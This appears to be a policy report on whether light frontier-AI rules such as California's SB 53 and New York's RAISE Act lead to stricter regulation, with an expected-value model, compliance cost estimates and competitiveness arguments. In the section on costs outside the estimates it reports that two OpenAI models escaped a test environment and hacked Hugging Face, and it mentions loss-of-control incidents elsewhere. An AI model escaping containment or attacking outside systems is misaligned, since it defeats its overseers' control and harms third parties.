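# Modest Costs on AI Development as a Precedent for Stronger Regulation

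## What is the argument for modest costs now?

A handful of companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and since 2023 governments in the United States and Europe have begun to write rules specifically for that work. The American rules now in force are light. They require companies to publish or report information but leave them free to build the models they planned. Some people support these rules mainly because they expect them to lead to much stricter regulation, which they want but cannot get yet. Many opponents resist the rules because they expect this too, though both sides could be wrong.

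### Modest costs, licences, caps and pauses

A modest cost on AI development is a duty that a company can meet by spending some money or staff time, or by accepting some days of delay, after which it may carry on. The money, time and delay are the *compliance cost*. The usual examples are duties to publish a safety framework, to report safety incidents, and to notify a government of large training runs. A safety framework is a document that sets out how the company assesses and limits the gravest risks from its models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) requires safety frameworks and incident reports. A US executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, required companies to notify the government of large training runs.

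In its analysis of SB 53, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the approach "very light-touch" and noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what companies disclose. A company could choose weak precautions, but it would have to publish and follow them.

Such rules must define whom they cover. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and laws usually identify these companies by *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and imposes the heavier duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text reproduced by the legal database AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for presuming that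 a model poses systemic risk at 10²⁵ operations, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

A fixed compute threshold covers more models each year without any new vote, because frontier training compute keeps growing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that it doubles roughly every six months. At that pace, it would take about twenty months to grow tenfold, which is the gap between the two thresholds. The same paper finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack independent technical means to check the compute figures that companies report, so regulators enforcing a duty to notify must largely trust those figures.

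A licensing system requires a company to get a government's agreement before it starts. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes one in which only developers who submit to oversight may train potentially risky frontier models. A cap forbids anyone from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training above a specific amount of compute, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Three of those four also set a lower threshold at which licensing or monitoring begins.

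A pause stops the work entirely for a time. California's legislature received bills of several of these types on 7 December 2026. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), SB 11 would impose an outright moratorium, while SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies may devote to AI research and development, and could limit how fast capabilities advance.

### Precedent in courts and in legislatures

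A statute can set a political precedent by changing what legislators find normal or feasible. This differs from precedent in the courts, where lower courts must follow a higher court's ruling in similar cases. Passing one statute does not oblige a legislature to pass another. A legislature that has required safety frameworks may still refuse to require licences, and may repeal the frameworks too.

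The legal scholar Eugene Volokh allows for both kinds. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, Volokh (2003) argues that the political kind depends on whether other citizens, judges and legislators are likely to draw the line between the small step and the large one. It is therefore not enough to reply, as people often do, that anybody can see the difference. A legislature that requires developers to publish a plan might later require them to get permission, even though the two requirements are plainly different.

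Writers disagree about how much a first statute matters. The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (2026) rejects the idea that a society has only one chance to regulate AI, since people can amend a rule once they understand the problem better. But Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, stress that early choices can create "enduring path dependencies". Both can be right, because a law may be easy to amend on paper while its original design determines which amendments people think to propose. SB 53 includes a finding that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

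*Pre-emption*, in which a law from a higher level of government bars lower levels from making their own rules on the same matter, can prevent modest rules from leading to stricter ones. In December 2026 Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would stop states from regulating AI model development for three years. At the state level, a late amendment to SB 53 pre-empted local rules on frontier models. A light rule that includes pre-emption may leave less room for a strict one than there was before.

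### The argument as premises and as a sum

Call the light regulation on offer now the *first rule*, and the stricter regulation that supporters hope for, or opponents fear, the *stronger rule*. The supporters' argument then has five premises:

1. The stronger rule would be worth a great deal.
2. No legislature will pass it now.
3. The first rule can pass now, and it costs little.
4. Once adopted, the first rule makes the stronger rule more likely than it would otherwise have been.
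5. That gain in probability, multiplied by the value of the stronger rule, outweighs whatever the first rule costs beyond its direct benefit.

The first rule therefore deserves support. An opponent can accept premises 2, 3 and 4 but replace "worth a great deal" in premise 1 with "very harmful", and the same reasoning then supports voting against the rule.

Premise 2 had recent history behind it when California took up SB 53. The year before, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk. Premise 4 is the contested one, and it needs a quantity. The *precedent effect* is the change in the probability of the stronger rule that adopting the first rule causes. If the stronger rule has a 30% chance without the first rule and a 35% chance with it, the precedent effect is 5 percentage points. The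 whole argument then fits on one line:

**value of the first rule = direct benefit − cost + (precedent effect × value of the stronger rule)**

"Cost" here means the compliance cost of the first rule plus any other loss it causes, such as slower progress. Suppose both camps agree that the first rule has a direct benefit of 1 and a cost of 2, in arbitrary units. On its own merits the rule is worth −1, so nobody should want it. Now suppose the stronger rule is worth +100 to its supporters and −100 to its opponents.

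| Precedent effect | Value of the first rule to supporters of the stronger rule | Value of the first rule to opponents of the stronger rule |
|---|---|---|
| +5 points | 1 − 2 + 5 = **+4** | 1 − 2 − 5 = **−6** |
| 0 | 1 − 2 = **−1** | 1 − 2 = **−1** |
| −5 points | 1 − 2 − 5 = **−6** | 1 − 2 + 5 = **+4** |

With a precedent effect of +5 points, supporters of strict regulation should back a rule that they think slightly wasteful, and opponents should fight it far harder than its cost would warrant. At −5 points, supporters should resist the light rule and opponents should vote for it. The effect might be negative because a light law lets legislators say that they have dealt with the matter. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope June*, a later summary of the 2003 article, Volokh allows for this reversal, since gun registration might energise gun-rights groups and make broader gun control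 harder to pass.

The break-even point is the net cost of the first rule divided by the value of the stronger one, here 1/100, or one percentage point. Supporters of the stronger rule gain from the first if the precedent effect is above +1 point, and opponents gain if it is below −1. Between those values, both should reject the first rule. If the stakes were 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even point would be a tenth of a point. The higher someone thinks the stakes of the stronger rule are, the smaller the precedent effect needed to change whether they should support the first. But nobody can measure a one-point change in the chance that a legislature will pass a law it has not yet drafted. Evidence can at best suggest the effect's direction and whether it is large.

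The same calculation shows how a rule that everyone likes can fail. If the direct benefit rises from 1 to 3, both camps value the first rule at +1 on its merits. But with a precedent effect of +5 points, opponents of the stronger rule still put the total at −4 and vote no. Volokh calls this loss the "slippery slope inefficiency".

This is an ordinary expected value calculation, although this kind of reasoning has a poor reputation among philosophers. Volokh likewise bases the decision on how much one likes the first step, how much one dislikes the later one, and how likely the first is to lead others to support the later one. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, build on the proposal that Bayesian decision theory can separate strong slippery slope arguments from weak ones. Under that proposal, a large feared harm makes for a strong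 argument only if the link to it is credible.

The argument requires that a light law help cause a stricter one. If the stricter law would have passed anyway because frightening incidents changed voters' minds, the light law had no effect as a precedent. Mowshowitz writes that SB 27 would have been well outside the range of politically acceptable ideas a year earlier, and he attributes the change to events. If he is right, the passage of time from SB 53 to SB 27 is weak evidence for premise 4.

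### Direct benefit and better evidence

People also defend light rules for their direct benefits, apart from any precedent they set. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told the Assembly committee that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and other companies already followed, and that without the law companies might face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. The claimed benefit would not depend on California passing another AI law. Conversely, a rule might do almost nothing for safety and still make the next rule easier to pass.

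A third defence, between these two, is that the first rule produces information that will help later legislators make better decisions. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes SB 53 this way, as disclosure that builds evidence for future regulation without restricting what models can do. The fullest version is Singer, Ziosi and colleagues' *Trust but Verify*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. It calls SB 53 "a critical first step" that should not be "the final chapter", and presents it as a way out of a dilemma, since legislators may entrench bad policy if they act early but may act too late if they wait.

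Someone can accept this defence without wanting the stronger rule. Suppose a legislator thinks the danger is as likely to be real as not, and that the stronger rule is worth +100 if it is real and −100 if it is not. Suppose also that incident reports would raise the stronger rule's chances by 5 percentage points in the first case and lower them by 5 in the second. The precedent effect averages out at zero, but the reports add 5 units to the first rule's value in either case, because 0.05 × 100 and −0.05 × −100 both equal 5. For this legislator the rule from the table is worth +4.

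All of that depends on the reports being informative. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), which introduces a bill to toughen SB 53, states that it is unclear whether any incident in the past year met that law's reporting threshold. It adds that much of what the public knows about recent loss-of-control incidents came from companies' voluntary disclosures.

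### Who holds which position

Singer and colleagues are the clearest example of people who support the light rule and expect more to follow. Secure AI Project and Encode sponsored SB 53 in 2025 and are co-sponsoring AB 1, Bauer-Kahan's tougher bill. Their support for both bills is consistent with the precedent argument but does not prove that they relied on it, since they may have thought each bill worth passing on its merits.

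Some advocates of an international ban on superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human) also support weak rules, but concede they do not know whether premise 4 is true. They can name some weak rules that were followed by strong ones and others that were not. Where a strong rule did follow, a general change in attitudes may have caused both rules.

Others on the strict side reject light rules. In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) warned in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* that defeating the ban would not be enough, because weak regulation "is as bad as none". In terms of the sum, this puts the direct benefit near zero and the precedent effect at zero or below.

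Opponents of strict rules made the precedent argument openly in the fight over SB 53. Albergotti (2025) reported in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, an article for the news site Semafor, that AI companies opposed the bill "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope", although it required less of them than the bill that Newsom had vetoed. OpenAI warned legislators that they might create the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is a 1970 California environmental law that began as a seemingly simple requirement and led to long court battles over building projects. This comparison expresses a slightly different fear, that the first rule will itself become more burdensome without a second statute. Albergotti had also heard that the White House saw the bill as one more reason for a federal block on state AI laws. If so, the first rule was encouraging federal pre-emption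 that could stop a stronger one.

Some opponents made different arguments. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee quotes, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected mostly to the bill's contents. They criticized the revenue threshold, the risk to trade secrets, and a fine of up to $1 million for what might be a paperwork error. They used the word "precedent" once, about special whistleblower rules for a single industry. Companies and their staff don't always agree, either. Mowshowitz reports that by December 2026 an OpenAI employee, Jason Wolfe, had endorsed both AB 1 and SB 27.

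Salib's *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* describes a group of writers who fit neither camp. They accept that AI could soon cause large-scale disasters and that targeted rules against catastrophic risk are necessary, but they oppose each such bill when it appears. They accept most of premise 1 but resist premise 3, because they find every proposed first rule too costly or poorly designed.

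## How large are the costs of light AI rules?

The case for starting with a light rule depends on the rule being cheap. For companies that train frontier models, the published estimates mostly support this, ranging from tens of thousands of dollars a year for reporting duties to about €1.4 million per model for a much heavier set of European duties. But the estimates are closer to informed guesses than to measurements. Most of the people who made them wanted either more regulation or less, and they left out some costs that could be far larger than the paperwork.

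### An estimate for the strictest European draft

In December 2023, as EU institutions approached their final negotiations on the AI Act, *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, by the policy nonprofit The Future Society (2023), estimated the cost of the strictest duties then proposed for general-purpose models. These duties, in Article 28b of the European Parliament's draft, would have required developers to test their models with the help of independent experts, write technical documentation and run a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for checking and recording compliance. The estimated cost was 0.07% to 1.34% of the investment in a model, depending on the model's size.

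The highest percentage is for the smallest model considered, trained with 10²⁴ operations. Internal evaluation would take five extra staff three months and cost €362,500 at San Francisco salaries. An outside evaluation would cost about €92,000, and a 10% chance of failing it and paying for another raises the expected cost to €101,162. Of the €360,000 for documentation and quality management, €330,000 is for the quality management system and €30,000 is for documentation. The documentation figure is the top of a range that The Future Society took from the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment.

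| | Model of 10²⁴ operations | Model of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,042 |
| External evaluation | €101,162 | €410,201 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| **Total compliance cost** | **€823,662** | **€1,414,243** |
| Investment in the model | €60.7 million | €1,992.5 million |
| **Share of investment** | **1.36%** | **0.07%** |

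(The published 1.34% fits if one divides by the investment and the compliance cost together.)

The share falls because compliance costs grow much more slowly than total investment. The larger model uses a hundred times as much compute, and The Future Society assumed that spending on chips, other hardware and energy rises in proportion. Staff costs stay the same, so total investment grows about 33-fold. Internal evaluation takes only a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, and documentation costs the same for every model, so compliance costs grow only 1.7-fold.

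Some of the assumptions make the percentages look smaller. About two-thirds of the €60.7 million is a year's pay for half of OpenAI's staff, and a company with a smaller team would invest less. With no staff costs, the share would be 4.3%. The Future Society also charged the full purchase price of the chips to a single model, although a company can reuse them for the next one. Other assumptions make the percentages look larger, such as the high salaries and a 90% chance that the largest models fail their first outside evaluation.

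The Future Society made these estimates in a document that recommends "more stringent binding requirements" than negotiators were then considering, and it describes the estimates as back-of-the-envelope calculations. The cost in euros is still more useful than the percentage because it does not depend on how one counts the investment.

### Hours of reporting in the United States

The US government's estimate was much lower because it covered only reporting. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to implement the notification duty in the 2023 executive order. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2024), companies would report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions about security, model ownership and safety tests.

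The bureau estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and judged that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. It did not explain its method or give a dollar figure. The total works out to about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for five. The bureau wanted to issue the rule, so it had some reason to keep the estimate low.

Trade groups whose members might have had to file the reports thought the bureau's estimate of 333 hours was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) told the bureau that the figure "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) cites a survey of members and lists the teams that would have to contribute, from computing infrastructure and safety testing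 to sales forecasting and legal. It also treats 333 hours as the bureau's maximum, when that figure is the lowest average the bureau's numbers allow. Neither group offered its own estimate. CCIA also objected to the quarterly schedule and asked for annual or twice-yearly reports, and the software industry's association, SIIA (2024), objected to the schedule too.

In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, asked three language models to play a compliance officer and estimate the hours that the Commerce rule would take in its first year. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic. The evidence for this rule is thin, because one estimate was below the official average and another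 only slightly above it. Rinehart also did not observe compliance at any real company. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers them as a gut check.

Official paperwork estimates do have a poor record, but some are too high and others too low. In a 2018 review that Rinehart cites, the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, examined 200 of them. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

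Rinehart also repeats a much larger figure for the Commerce rule, $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, from Peko Wan, the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments firm. Dividing those sums by the whole industry's 5,000 hours gives $114 and $163 an hour, which are plausible professional rates, so Wan may have priced the industry's hours instead of one company's share.

### The European figures of 17% and €400,000

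People arguing about the cost of AI regulation still cite two figures from 2021, but neither covers the training of frontier models. The proposed AI Act then had no separate duties for general-purpose models and placed its main burdens on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide whom to hire.

The 17% comes from a study that the European Commission paid for and published in April 2021. The Brussels think tank CEPS wrote it with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone. DataGuidance's *EU* news item reported the result as 17% of "total AI investment costs", which is too broad. A Commission official, replying to a critic who had applied the costs widely, told Tech Monitor that the proposal "applies only to high-risk AI applications". The Commission's impact assessment expected only 10% of AI systems to be high-risk. If those systems cost about as much to build as others, a 17% burden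 on 10% of systems averages 1.7% of all AI investment. But the Commission was defending its own bill, and the 10% was contested. The German MEP Axel Voss called the definition of high-risk systems expansive and requested a substitute assessment (Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*).

Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank opposed to the proposal, wrote that a small or mid-sized company deploying a high-risk system would face costs of up to €400,000 (Mueller, in *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*). Haataja and Bryson (2021), in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, call the centre a "high-profile US lobbyist".

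CEPS (2021) traced the €400,000 figure to its own study, which estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. The upper estimate plus one year's maintenance is €401,400. Only providers of high-risk products need such a system, and only those without one would pay the full amount. Commission staff left this cost out of their impact assessment because, they said, most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system. Mueller included it, as ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) recounts. The €400,000 is therefore a fair upper figure for a small company that has no such system.

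People have repeated both numbers without some of these conditions. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), which argues that software will have to take over compliance work, gives 17% as a possible share of the cost of "an AI system" without mentioning high-risk uses. The Future Society used the same €330,000 figure for the cost of a quality management system. That amount could wipe out a small company's profits, but it is about half of one percent of the cost of a €60.7 million model.

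### SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

Nobody appears to have published a per-company cost estimate for SB 53, although it has been in force since January 2026. According to the National Law Review, large developers must publish a safety framework, review it every year and update it within 30 days of any material change. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) and maintain an anonymous channel for employees' concerns. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 omits some stricter duties from SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, including annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down fully. Those would probably have cost developers more than any of the duties SB 53 kept.

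The only estimate in hours for New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) is also Rinehart's. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025), an op-ed opposing the bill, uses the language-model method to estimate 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. The first-year range is roughly half to one and a half full-time jobs.

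The top of the range is somewhat doubtful. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a Claude output posted online, gives almost the same upper figures, 2,800 hours at first and 1,600 a year afterwards, but its breakdown by task adds up to only 2,600 and 1,115 hours.

Rinehart's estimate also applies to an older version of the RAISE Act. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still required annual independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). In 2026 the legislature rewrote the act to align it with SB 53, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster expects this to ease compliance for companies that operate under both laws (*New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). A developer can also use a system card, which companies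 already tend to release with a new model, as its required transparency report (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

Estimates of compliance costs should include only the work that a company would not have done anyway. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the sponsor of the RAISE Act, claimed that the bill would require few changes from most AI companies. Bores had a reason to understate the burden because he wanted the bill to pass, but Anthropic had told California legislators much the same about SB 53.

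The EU's code of practice doesn't come with a cost estimate either. Developers can follow the code to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. On cost, *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports only a remark that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources". The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

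Rinehart (2025), in *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, estimated larger costs of $2 million to $6 million per company over a decade. That figure can easily be confusing here because it is for AB 1018, a broad bill on automated decisions about people, not for frontier training.

### Costs outside the estimates

Estimates based on staff hours leave out the cost of delay while a model is evaluated. The Future Society assumed that outside evaluations would last one to three months, but it counted only fees and wages. It put the hardware for its largest model at about €1.94 billion. If the chips last four years, each month of their life is worth about €40 million, nearly thirty times the whole compliance bill. A company would put idle chips to other work, so a month's delay would cost less than that, but it could still cost many times as much as the paperwork. SB 53 mostly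 avoids this cost because developers publish their report when they release a model and don't need anyone's approval first.

Unclear rules also cost money, because companies pay lawyers to interpret them and may do more than the law requires to be safe. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The Chamber of Commerce could not tell whether the Commerce rule required a company to keep reporting a computing cluster it had already reported, and CCIA found the rule's definition of a training run unclear. Regulators can fix such problems cheaply if they do so before the rule takes effect.

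Disclosure rules can expose companies' sensitive information, a risk that counts of hours leave out. The Commerce reports would have covered how companies protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The bureau promised confidentiality but planned to collect quarterly notifications by email. CCIA asked for a more secure method and an explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests. New York lets companies redact trade secrets and security details from published reports, which lowers the risk, but justifying each redaction adds work.

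The safeguards themselves may cost the most. In July 2026 two of OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53 and require companies to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing. OpenAI said its own stronger safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed "meaningful compute" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). It had also paused some internal work on its Astra model until better security was in place.

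OpenAI had reasons to stress the expense. It needed to show regulators and investors that it was taking the breach seriously, and costly requirements might hold back its competitors. Still, it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and its claim fits what is known about the safeguards, since monitoring models throughout training takes staff time and computing power. OpenAI took on these costs after its own incident, so they are weak evidence of what SB 53 costs and better evidence of what the stronger rule it was requesting would cost.

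### When is a cost modest?

Whether a cost is modest depends on who is paying it. A rule's extra cost can reasonably be called modest if the highest credible estimate is below 1% of annual revenue for the smallest company that must meet all of the rule's duties. The rule must also leave the company free to train and release models with a delay of no more than a few days, because a percentage of revenue doesn't measure the effect of holding a model back for months. The 1% line is somewhat arbitrary, but the results below are not close to it.

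The table applies SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold to the American estimates that are given in hours. It converts the hours to dollars at two hourly rates from Rinehart's work: $100.61, the wage for lawyers in an official California study, and $395, a market rate for contract software engineers.

| Estimate of hours in the first year | Cost at $100.61 an hour | Cost at $395 an hour | Higher cost as a share of $500 million |
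|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official average: 333 | $33,503 | $131,535 | 0.03% |
| Commerce rule, Rinehart's highest: 1,140 | $114,695 | $450,300 | 0.09% |
| RAISE Act as first drafted, Rinehart's highest: 2,810 | $282,714 | $1,109,950 | 0.22% |

Even if the last figure is too low, the true cost would have to be four and a half times as high to reach 1%. The estimate leaves out outside auditors' fees, but it comes from a critic of the bill and covers heavier duties than those in SB 53. Light disclosure rules therefore pass the test comfortably for the companies they now cover in full. A law that put the same duties on a start-up with $5 million in revenue would fail it, since $1.1 million would be 22% of that revenue.

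The costs of mandatory safeguards are harder to judge. The Future Society assumed a cost of roughly €2 billion for the largest model it considered. If monitoring during training took even one percent of that, it would cost €20 million, which is fourteen times the group's estimate for all the compliance work on that model and far more than any reporting duty described here. A law that required such monitoring might no longer count as modest.

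## Do modest costs harm competitiveness?

Reporting duties like those in SB 53 cost too little to change which country leads in AI, where companies develop it or who can afford to compete. Heavier rules might change all three. The precedent is therefore a better objection to these duties than their direct cost. If a light rule makes a heavy one more likely, investors have reason to count part of the heavy rule's cost today.

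### Falling behind China

The usual objection is that regulation slows American developers while Chinese ones carry on. When California was considering SB 53, OpenAI (2025) told Governor Newsom that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey US state laws and would gain from "patchwork regulations that bog down their US competitors". This objection is about the combined effect of many laws. If fifty states each passed a separate law costing $1.1 million, the highest estimate for the first draft of New York's RAISE Act, the total would be $55 million, or 11% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. That is close to a worst case, because laws that require the same documents don't each cost the full amount.

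Joshua Levine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in June 2025 that the largest cost of regulation is the products nobody builds because of it. A count of staff hours would leave those out. But Levine's clearest example is a rule requiring companies to get approval each time they alter a model or use it for a new task, and SB 53 requires no approval.

The fullest reply is *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University. Abiri argues that deregulating to beat a rival makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow development enough to matter, and arriving first makes a country safer even after counting the dangers of deploying AI with little oversight. Abiri thinks all three claims are false.

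The evidence on the US lead over China in AI has shifted since Abiri wrote. Abiri relied on Stanford's AI Index, in which the top US model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap still looked small for much of 2026. Stanford's next report put it at 2.7%, according to *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026). In June, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6%, a record low by its measure, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In July, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked a Chinese model, Kimi K3, third in the world. In October, the state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

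By early December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, according to the entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng's *美国大模型为何再度领先？* (2026). Qi notes that a Kimi model had ranked fourth under the firm's old tests. Part of the change came from harder tests that the firm introduced in late October, with more software engineering, scientific research and unpublished questions. But the gap also grew under the new tests, from 12 points to 18 in just over a month, according to *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu.

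Scores on different tests can't be compared directly, so it helps to measure the American lead in time. The research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Its data run to the end of 2025, so the lead may be longer now.

The likely causes of the wider gap have little to do with safety rules. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the companies, who said that the Chinese developer Z.AI was late with its next flagship model. This was partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Another developer, Moonshot, expected to need a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it lost access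 to overseas computing power. Qi adds that American companies increasingly use their own models to speed up research, so having more capable models could also help them advance faster than their Chinese rivals.

If so, leads may last longer than Abiri expected, and each month of lead may be worth more, which helps the case for deregulation. Yet the lead was wide at the end of SB 53's first year in force. SB 53 probably didn't cause this, but its costs were evidently too small to prevent it.

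### How much would a rule have to slow research?

Abiri gives examples of regulation that seemed to speed up development, but several of them are weak. IBM reported that adopting shared standards for tracking data cut the time it needed to clear outside data by 58%, but this was a company's account of its own programme. Firms in a British "sandbox", where they test financial products under a regulator's supervision, raised 15% more funding. But a sandbox works partly by relaxing the normal rules, so its success does little to support adding more of them. Median review times for new drugs in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress let the regulator charge fees and set deadlines. This shows that a better-run approval system can be faster, but not how it compares with having no approval system. These cases do support Abiri's narrower point that a rule's design affects how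 much it slows an industry.

China's own rules are better evidence against the objection. Since 2023 China has required security assessments and content reviews before companies release generative AI to the public. Abiri reports that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators assessed it. Approval later became faster, and by March 2025 companies had registered 346 services. Many of these rules exist to control political content, so they don't make Chinese models safe in the sense that SB 53's supporters care about. But complying with them still takes Chinese companies more time than any American disclosure rule requires.

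China may regulate AI further. On 3 November 2026 its economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Although this announcement is not a law, it makes it harder to argue that American companies face a rival with no rules.

A cost of the present size would matter in this race only if it slowed research by far more than the hours spent on compliance. Suppose a developer has 1,000 technical staff, who together work about two million hours a year. If all 2,810 hours in the highest RAISE Act estimate came out of their research time, research would slow by 0.14%, or about half a day a year, against a lead of roughly seven months. To lose a month of lead each year, the developer would have to slow down by about 8%.

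A rule that stopped work could harm a developer's competitiveness more than modest costs would. If a developer had to pause training for a three-month outside evaluation, it could lose nearly half of a seven-month lead. A three-month delay before public release would set it back less, because it could keep using the model internally and start on the next one.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, by the British policy researchers Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), adds that most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from using it, since competition limits what developers can charge. If so, a country that wants growth should worry more about obstacles to adoption than about rules for a few developers. The paper also warns that a large accident could do the industry more harm than regulation, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did to nuclear power. The argument about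 adoption is less reassuring to someone concerned about military advantage, which may depend on having the best model.

### Companies and investment leaving

A company can respond to a rule by moving its offices or by withdrawing its products. Moving offices helps only if the rule depends on where the company works. If the rule covers everyone who offers a model in a jurisdiction, the company can escape it only by giving up its customers there. Doing so to avoid a rule that costs $1.1 million a year would make sense only if the company expected less than about $1.1 million a year in profit from those customers. That is unlikely in markets as large as California and the EU.

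Harm to competitiveness is more plausible in a smaller market. Ritchie and colleagues warn that if the UK demands things that companies don't already do, some may stop selling there. They propose building on existing commitments and the EU's requirements, which they think would let the UK set a high bar "without driving innovation offshore". However, a rule that stays close to what companies already do gives them less reason to leave but also changes their behaviour less.

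Companies' threats to leave are poor evidence of what they will do. In May 2023, as Abiri notes, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if regulations there were too strict. By August 2025, OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice and was asking California to accept that signature as compliance with the state's rules.

In 2023 venture capital investment in US start-ups was 165% greater than in EU start-ups, and 36 of the world's 50 largest technology companies were American while only three were European. Levine calls the EU's approach to regulation a key cause of these gaps, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of regulation from that of other differences between the US and the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, whose work Abiri cites, blames Europe's fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour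 markets far more than its digital laws. Before-and-after studies of a single law are more useful, and there are several on the EU's privacy law.

### Small firms and regulatory moats

A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company, and lawmakers address this with thresholds. In SB 53, a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations is meant to identify the most capable models, and a revenue threshold limits the heavier duties to companies that can easily pay.

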